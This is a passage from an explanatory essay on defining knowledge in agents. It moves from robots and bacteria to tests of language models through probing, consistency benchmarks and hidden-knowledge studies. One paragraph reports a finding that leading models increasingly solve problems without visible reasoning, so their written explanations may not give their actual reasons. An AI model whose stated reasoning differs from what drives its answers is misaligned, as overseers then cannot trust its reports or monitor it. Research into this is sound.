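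The evidence from real cells is mixed. The commentary *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) notes that bacteria following chemical gradients may lose most of the information available at their surface without needing more than they keep. *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) cites evidence that *E. coli* climbs gradients with near-optimal information transfer, but also that some animal potassium channels have evolved towards transferring less information. In *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (2026), performance depends on the flow of information from what a bacterium senses to how it moves, and from how it moves to what it senses. Different combinations of the two flows can work equally well.

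An agent with more information about its surroundings won't necessarily do better. The foragers also raise a problem for Kolchinsky and Wolpert if we read semantic information as knowledge. Sowinski and colleagues calculate that a fast enough forager would be practically immortal even with a useless sensor, because it would keep running into food by chance. Such a forager with a perfect sensor would still turn towards every piece of food it detected, but information about the food's direction would have almost no value for it. On that reading, an animal would know less about where its food is just because there is plenty of it, which seems odd.

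### Moving an agent without warning

Flint also tried to define knowledge by its effects, but looked at how well an agent performs a task rather than whether it survives. In one example, a computer has to send a message to a satellite and has enough power for only one attempt. At first, its chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. As it collects observations, it commits to one position, and it would do badly if the satellite were anywhere else. On this view, knowledge makes an agent's success depend more on the world being as the agent takes it to be.

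Flint's test is to leave an agent in one environment for a while, then suddenly move it to another. We compare its performance there with how it would have performed if it had started there. The more its performance suffers from the move, over many similar environments, the more it had learned about the first one.

A go-kart with a camera detects an upcoming right turn and prepares for it. If we swapped the turn for a left one at the last moment, the go-kart would handle it worse than a left turn it had detected in advance. A go-kart that turns only after hitting a wall would do equally well with or without the swap, so it scores zero, even if it carries a data recorder.

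We can run the same test on the parcel robot by moving the parcel just after the camera has looked. If we move it from bay 3 to bay 5, a robot with the 90% camera has a 1 in 70 chance of driving to the right bay, compared with 9 in 10 if the parcel had been in bay 5 all along. A robot with its camera jammed at 3 drives to bay 3 either way, so it scores zero even if the parcel was in bay 3 when it looked. The test therefore handles the jammed camera well.

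However, this test can count inflexibility as knowledge. If the robot looked again on its way to the bay, moving the parcel would barely affect its performance, but the robot would know just as much about where the parcel had been. A robot whose wheels had worn to fit the ruts in one aisle would do worse in another, but the wear on its wheels isn't knowledge.

Flint's own counterexample is a ship that makes an accurate map of a coastline and sinks before anyone else sees it. Nobody's actions depended on the map, so under the test there was no knowledge. Yet anyone who had boarded the ship could have watched an accurate map being made. Flint concluded that we should be able to recognise knowledge that nobody ever uses, or else understand why we can't.

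Charlie Steiner commented on Flint's post that we count the map as knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to the agents around them. To predict this from the positions of the map's atoms, we would also need a model of who might read it. Another commenter, johnswentworth, suggested treating a lack of information as a limit on what an agent can choose. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them the same, and a note identifying each kind removes that limit. The ship's map would then count as knowledge, because the crew could have used it to choose a different course for each coastline. But the shifted register also lets the robot act differently for each bay, even though it acts wrongly every time.

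### Functions from evolution and training

A map that nobody reads still has the function of helping people find their way. In her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan explained what mental states are about by their biological functions, an approach called teleosemantics. Kolchinsky and Wolpert repeat a well-known example, in which a frog snaps at any small black spot it sees. Natural selection favoured this response because such spots tended to be flies, and eating flies was good for frogs. The frog's internal state therefore has the function of indicating flies. It keeps that function when the spot is a pellet someone has thrown, so in that case the state is false, as the error test requires.

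In the frog's evolutionary past, though, flies, food and small black spots usually went together, so it isn't obvious which of them the state indicates. Millikan looks at the parts of the animal that use the signal. The frog's stomach could do its job only if the spot was food, so the state indicates food. Similarly, we could argue that a 3 in the robot's register is about the parcel rather than a brown patch in the image, because the gripper can do its job only if there is a parcel in the bay.

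Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject this approach because it applies only to things that have undergone natural selection, which excludes synthetic organisms and perhaps the earliest precursors of cells. They also want a theory that depends on how a system interacts with its environment, whatever its origin. If an exact copy of the parcel robot came together by chance, it would deliver parcels as well as the original, but on a theory based on history its register would not be about anything. A defender of teleosemantics could accept this and reply that history supplies a standard for what a state should indicate, which their theory lacks. Without such a standard, Kolchinsky and Wolpert had no way to say that the shifted register was wrong about the bay.

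Artificial agents can get functions without natural selection. The parcel robot's designer, for example, gave its register a function. Training a neural network is a little like natural selection, because it favours weight changes that improve the network's score. If training preserved a state because it occurred when customers were angry, that state might therefore have the function of indicating that a customer is angry.

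This differs from Dretske's account of learning in a way that helps with Fodor's objection about glare that might have occurred during calibration. There was no glare, so it didn't affect the engineers' decision to keep the camera's settings, and a theory based on what actually happened can ignore it.

A problem like the frog's remains for things that did coincide during training, such as the truth and the evaluators' judgements in Friedl and colleagues' proof. If every evaluation was correct, a state that matched the truth also matched the judgements, so the state's history doesn't settle which of the two it has the function of indicating.

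### What a competent agent must contain

An agent's competence can be evidence of what it contains. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and doesn't act at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

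The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot's gripper lifts a parcel on 80% of attempts, and we want to work out this figure from the robot's behaviour. We tell it either to turn left and then succeed in at most 50 of its next 100 lifts, or to turn right and then succeed in more than 50. A competent robot will turn right. If we keep raising the number from 50, it will start turning left at about 80. By repeating this for every state and action, we get an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

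$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition probability of 0.8 and goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.057 if the agent is perfect, and at most 0.08 if it succeeds half as often as the best agent. But Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent only pursues goals it must achieve with its next action, even perfect performance puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

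They also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error in the extracted model fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Others have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although randomness makes the extracted model less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent must have a predictive internal state if it does well enough on average at certain prediction tasks. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that see only their own history, so any model of the environment has to be in their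 memory.

These results link the action-based approach to truth, because an agent can't succeed at many long tasks if its behaviour reflects a badly mistaken picture of how its environment works. But the model covers only how the environment changes. It doesn't include where the parcel is now, because the theorem assumes the agent can see that. The theorem also doesn't apply to the parcel robot, which has only one kind of task. And it doesn't rule out luck, since a randomly generated program that happened to be equally competent would contain an equally good model.

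Richens and colleagues say that they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows, and that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. But they describe a variation that comes closer to finding an agent's beliefs. This variation assumes only that the agent acts competently according to some model of its own, and it recovers that model even if the model is inaccurate.

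### Useful falsehoods and idle truths

Suppose the warehouse has a loading dock, and the robot's map shows the edge half a metre closer than it is. The robot's brakes are slow, so with an accurate map it would drive off the edge. The error makes it brake early enough to stop. The false entry is useful, but it isn't knowledge, because the edge isn't where the map shows it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert could reply that the entry carries accurate information, since the real edge is always half a metre further on. Flint could say that the robot has learned how to stay on the dock. Both replies are reasonable, but neither identifies the robot's mistake. Millikan could say that the entry is false if its function is to show where the edge is. But if a technician moved the line deliberately, its function may be to stop the robot in time, which it does.

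A robot's survival may also not depend on its task. Suppose the parcel robot recharges itself from a wall socket whether or not it makes deliveries. It needs information about the socket to keep running, but none about the parcel. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, it therefore has no semantic information about the parcel's location, even if it drives to the right bay every day.

They could reply that we should consider a longer period, because the owner will eventually scrap a robot that never delivers anything. But the answer would then depend on the owner's patience. They could also choose a different viability function. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies their framework to an engineered system and counts information that the system needs to achieve its goal or maintain its existence.

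This is sensible for a robot with a manual. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to theories that rely on goals assigned from outside, because the information then has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. They acknowledge that a scientist also has to choose the viability function, but they think survival is a more universal standard than any particular goal. Flint's test also needs a measure of performance. For a trained system with no reliable manual, we would first have to find out what its goals are.

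Truths that an agent never uses are a problem for both theories. If nobody orders a delivery this morning, the robot still seems to know where the parcel is, even though scrambling its register would make no difference. Kolchinsky and Wolpert could reply that their measure averages over many mornings, including some with deliveries, but that wouldn't help with facts that never matter. Most people who know that Vienna is the capital of Austria would live just as long without knowing it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert could fairly add that they set out to define semantic information, not knowledge.

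We can avoid this problem by requiring only that the agent be able to act on what it knows. The register meets this requirement even on a quiet morning, because it is connected to the steering program, which would respond if an order came in. The photographs on the disk fail it because no program can read them. An engineer can check both cases by tracing the connections, without waiting for a delivery.

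## What do tests of language models show about what they know?

Nobody can yet trace the connections behind most facts in a large language model the way an engineer can trace those behind the parcel robot's register. Researchers instead ask the model questions, change the evidence in its instructions, or examine the activity inside its network. Each kind of test relies on some notion of knowledge, and a model can pass one test and fail another on the same fact.

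### Five definitions and a platypus

Many researchers have counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ___". But a model might answer "Berlin" here and "Hamburg" when the sentence is reworded. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, therefore took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out how to test a language model against each. They tried some of the tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, long-superseded model, using the fact that platypuses are mammals.

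| Knowledge as | What the model must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Have high confidence in the fact and in everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that contradicts it | Does not know |
| Justified true belief | Have high confidence in the fact, with supporting reasoning or training data | Knows |
| Something basic that we cannot analyse | Hold the fact in a "knowledge bank" | No useful test |
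| Belief from intellectual virtue | Believe the fact only because it aims at the truth | Not tried |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | Have high confidence in the fact and probably be right about relevant consequences | Knows |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs, which would imply that platypuses are not mammals, so it failed the true-belief test. When asked to explain step by step, it listed the features platypuses share with other mammals and noted that laying eggs is unusual among them, so it passed the test for justified true belief. It also passed the prediction test, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right for most mammals.

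The example shows how much the verdict depends on the definition, but counting the model's answer as a failure is harsh, because "Mammals do not lay eggs" is a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "birds fly", and a zoologist might give the same answer to a quick question. Requiring a believer to accept everything that follows from a belief also brings back the problem of logical omniscience, and a researcher can check only a sample of the consequences.

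Fierro and colleagues match some definitions of knowledge poorly to philosophers. They attribute justified true belief to Nozick, who is better known for the sensitivity condition, and describe Gettier's 1963 paper as a challenge to Nozick. They attribute the "knowledge bank" to Williamson, but their version allows the bank to contain falsehoods, and Williamson holds that nobody can know a falsehood.

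They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The respondents read an imaginary case in which forensic and DNA analysis had established that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements expressing the five definitions. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers. 62% of them agreed with it, while 47% agreed with justified true belief. Among computer scientists, 57% agreed with each of these two definitions. 84% of philosophers rejected the "knowledge bank", though this is little evidence against Williamson's actual view.

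In one survey, 54% of the philosophers said that large language models do not have knowledge now, and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Larger shares of both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought that such models could have knowledge in theory. The respondents came from mailing lists and personal contacts, and 11% of the philosophers is only about six people. The survey is better evidence of disagreement among experts about what knowledge requires than of what any model knows.

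A model's understanding of the word "know" can be tested separately from what it knows. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, wrote 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief, based on 500 true statements and 500 false variants of them. One task has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", to which the answer is always yes. Fifteen models, all since superseded, answered correctly 92.1% of the time when p was true but only 54.4% when it was false. They did better on false beliefs, at 80.7%, when the belief belonged to someone called James or Mary. The models also had trouble with the principle that a person can know something only if it is true.

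These questions test whether a model can apply the truth requirement to other people, not whether the model meets it. The parcel robot has no word for knowledge, but it may still know where the parcel is. Conversely, a language model could answer every question about "know" and "believe" correctly and still be wrong about the capital of Australia.

### Giving the right answer every time

Someone who believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria will normally say so when asked, however the question is worded. If belief is a disposition of this kind, one right answer is weak evidence of it, and a run of right answers is much stronger evidence.

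*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around this idea. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations in the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

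The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. But when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variations in a family, they averaged 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Some drop is inevitable, because a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Even so, the results show that a model may be able to answer a simple question without doing so reliably.

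Asking a model a question several times, with variations, helps show whether it was right by luck. A guess is unlikely to be right every time. When a variation changes the right answer, it also tests whether the model's answer changes to match, just as moving the parcel tests the robot.

Inconsistent answers are weaker evidence that a model lacks beliefs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. If the parcel stayed in bay 3 and the camera, which is right 90% of the time, looked at it ten times, we would expect about one wrong number even if the robot's software handled every reading perfectly. Some of the models' errors may likewise come from unreliable vision rather than faulty reasoning.

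Consistency also doesn't establish truth by itself. The imaginary model that learned from documents with Canberra and Ottawa swapped could name the wrong capital every time, however the question was worded. *Humanity's First Exam* would catch the mistake only because it compares answers with a key that people wrote.

### Does confidence follow the evidence?

A believer should also respond to evidence. The 2025 study *From Evidence to Belief*, which found that models handle true evidence better than conflicting or irrelevant evidence, measured this by placing different passages before a question. It asked for each model's best answer and how confident the model was in it. GPT-4o, a model that has since been superseded, gave these results on 200 science questions:

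| Evidence supplied | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Correct | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct, with some false sentences added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting with the correct answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70% |
| Right answer reached by luck | 90.2% | 88% |

Irrelevant evidence lowered the model's confidence more than conflicting evidence did. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared stronger and weaker support for the right answer, such as a reputable source and an anonymous post. The models were more confident with the stronger support, but not always more accurate.

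The results for conflicting evidence are hard to interpret because the confidence measured is in whichever answer the model gives. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one answer, reads a convincing but false passage, and switches to another answer with 90% confidence. Its measured confidence hasn't changed, but its credence in the first answer has fallen to 10% or less, as it should if the passage seemed trustworthy. To check whether a model follows Bayes' rule, we would need to track its credence in one fixed answer. On arithmetic problems with conflicting reasoning, the older GPT-3.5 was right only 2.3% of the time but 93% confident. It may well have been following the bad reasoning it was given.

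The passages closest to a Gettier case describe someone who reaches the right answer by luck, through a guess or a vague memory. The study concludes that models handle such evidence badly, since they use the answer even though its source is unreliable. But a vague memory is often more informative than no evidence, and a Bayesian who thought so would use it too. GPT-4o's confidence was also much closer to its accuracy with these passages than with no evidence.

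Different measures of confidence also gave different results. With the lucky passages, confidence rose slightly when the researchers measured it by the probability of the model's words or by repeated sampling, but not when the model stated its confidence as a number. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which quantity, if any, is the model's credence. It can show that the model's answer depends on the evidence it is given, which matters for justification and luck, but not whether the model had good grounds for what it learned in training.

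Changing the evidence at least reveals something that asking for reasons may not. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a written explanation may not give the model's actual reason for its answer. This weakens the test by which Llama-3 counted as having a justified belief about platypuses, because its explanation may have played no part in its earlier answer.

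### Reading a network's internal activity

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside the network. As a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces long lists of numbers. A probe is a small separate program, often a simple classifier, that researchers train to predict some property of the sentence from these numbers alone. If it succeeds on new sentences, the numbers must carry information about the property. Researchers have used probes to recover the positions of the pieces on an Othello board from a network trained only on lists of moves.

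Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the natural way to understand probing is as an estimate of mutual information. Let T be a property such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and R the network's internal representation of the word in its sentence. If H_q(T|R) is the average surprise of a probe q that predicts T from R, then:

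$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A better probe gives a higher and therefore closer estimate, so Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complicated. Many researchers had preferred simple probes because they feared that a powerful one would learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network had learned.

But this approach has the awkward consequence that training may add no information about grammar. A network turns each sentence into numbers by a fixed calculation. If it never gives two sentences the same numbers, which is a mild assumption when there are so many possible values, then the numbers determine the sentence and carry exactly as much information about nouns and verbs as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues note that even numbers drawn at random would almost certainly differ from one sentence to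 the next. By the same reasoning, a network with random weights has as much information about grammar as a trained one, provided that it also gives different sentences different numbers.

The parcel robot's register showed the same thing on a small scale, since mutual information can't distinguish the code the steering program reads from a randomly chosen one.

Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT, an early language model, with a control that represented each word without the sentence around it. For parts of speech, their estimates were higher for BERT than for the control in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. Most of what a probe finds may therefore come from the words themselves.

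The usual remedy is to measure how easily a probe can extract the information, for example with a measure of usable information. Researchers can also check whether the same probe does nearly as well on arbitrary labels, which would suggest that it is memorising. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends controls of this kind, and shows that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent. With good controls, a successful probe is evidence that a network has organised some information in a form that is easy to extract. This helps with the content test, but many other properties may be just as easy to extract, and the probe doesn't show which of them the network uses.

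### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Probes can also look for the answers to factual questions. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models contain facts that they do not state. They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones. If S is a way of scoring an answer to a question q, and Ω is the set of all pairs of a right answer a and a wrong answer b, the model's degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

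$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,b)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

The score can come from outside or inside the model. Outside scores use the probability that the model would produce the answer, or that it would output "True" when asked whether the answer is right. The inside score comes from a probe that reads the network's activity after the model has processed the question and the answer. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an inside score ranks the answers clearly better than any outside score.

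Gekhman and colleagues tested three small models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers. The probe beat every outside score for all three models. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

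One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", almost none. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo", which also counted as correct, second. Gekhman and colleagues call this a perfect ranking. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct, so an agent with this credence would consider the answer more likely wrong than right. On a threshold account of knowledge, such an agent would not know who makes the bus.

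Luck can also produce a perfect ranking. This example had two right answers and four wrong ones, so a random ranking would put both right answers on top one time in 15. Luck is unlikely to explain the average advantage over so many questions, but it may explain some of the cases in which a model appears to know a fact that it never states.

These results bear most directly on the use test, because the researchers built the probe and the experiment doesn't show that the model reads its own activity in the same way. If it doesn't, the hidden fact is more like an address in the robot's stored photographs, which an engineer could recover but the robot can't act on. Using the probe to choose from the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and adding the missing right answers would have raised it to 32%, but these are gains for the model and the probe together.

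Models may be able to use part of this information. For every model and type of question, asking the model whether a proposed answer was true ranked answers better than using the probability that it would produce them. People can likewise recognise a name that they couldn't recall. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores related facts, such as whether a model that names Paris as France's capital also places Paris in France. All three models are old and small, so the size of the gap may be quite different in current ones.

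### When is an internal state a belief?

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones has found something correlated with truth, which need not be a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that an internal state counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions. *Accuracy* means the state tracks the truth. *Coherence* means the supposed beliefs fit together, so the model doesn't mark both a sentence and its denial as true. *Uniformity* means the same kind of state represents truth across different subjects. *Use* means the model draws on the state when it produces its output.

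Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. They say the argument confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected human beings for having descendants rather than true beliefs, but people acquired many true beliefs along the way. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has done the same.

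They recommend looking inside language models because the usual ways of measuring human credences don't work well on them. An experimenter can pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, but a language model can't receive money, and the prospect of it may not motivate the model. But researchers can read every number in a network, change one and see what happens to the output. They can also return the model to the same starting point and try again, which nobody can do with a person.

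Of the four conditions, the hidden-knowledge experiment provides good evidence of accuracy on four kinds of fact. It tests uniformity only narrowly, and it doesn't test coherence or use. To test use, researchers could change the activity that the probe reads and see whether the model's answers change as predicted. If the answers don't change as predicted, the model may be relying on something else.

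These are sensible criteria for belief, and they cover much of the content, truth and use tests. But a state can meet every criterion without being knowledge. For example, the parcel robot's register is generally accurate and controls the steering, but on the morning of the jam its reading of 3 is correct only by luck.

If the people who label the sentences for a probe make no mistakes, it also remains unclear whether the probe detects a representation of truth or of human judgement, because the two then coincide, as they did in Friedl and colleagues' proof. Looking inside a model may help to separate them, but only if researchers find sentences that people judge wrongly and have another way of learning the truth.

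### Predicting orbits without finding the law

The tests so far mostly concern single facts. A network might also know how some part of the world works. Astronomy offers an old example of the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing the law behind it. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law relating force to mass and distance, which he could also apply to other problems.

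In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around their suns. The model learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it had already represented the masses and distances that determine the force, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn this.

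The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the predictions. It produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, so distance had no effect. The researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search found Newton's law every time.

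This test avoids a weakness of ordinary probes because it examines how the network uses its information on a new task. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to Othello. A transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but on new tasks it often treated identical boards differently and different boards alike. When the researchers trained networks to reproduce the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. They had apparently learned little more about the board than they needed to tell which moves were legal. Similarly, a parcel robot that had learned only which aisle to enter might fail to distinguish two bays in the same aisle.

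In a small further experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three general language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it. The models mostly failed to predict the remaining values. But the instructions did not identify the values as forces, so a model that could state and apply Newton's law might not have identified it as relevant. The result is therefore weak evidence about those models' knowledge of physics, and no evidence about the abilities of newer ones.

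Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure partly to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without a good map of space, it could hardly work out the distances it needed to find a law of gravity.

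Liu and colleagues gave a new transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training so that it learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from the network's activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two positions, the results were reversed. Liu and colleagues say the first network has a Keplerian world model and the second a Newtonian one.

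The Keplerian network predicted more accurately because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of noise. Accurate prediction is therefore a poor guide to which law a network has learned. The simulated planets did move in ellipses, so the Keplerian network was correct about them, but it had not learned a law that would also apply to other kinds of motion.

The evidence for the Newtonian network is weaker than the name suggests. In these simulations, a planet's position completely determines the force on it, so any network that preserves the position has full information about the force, as Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies. The probes show that the network with two positions put this information in a form that is easy to read. They don't show that the network uses it to make predictions, or that it would apply the same law to a new problem, the test that Vafa and colleagues'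 network failed. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike those in its training.

Neither result conflicts with the theorem that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their environment, because these networks had learned only to continue a sequence, not to achieve goals. Newton's law would be more useful to a network that had to steer spacecraft past unfamiliar planets, and that network's failures would be better evidence of whether it had learned the law.
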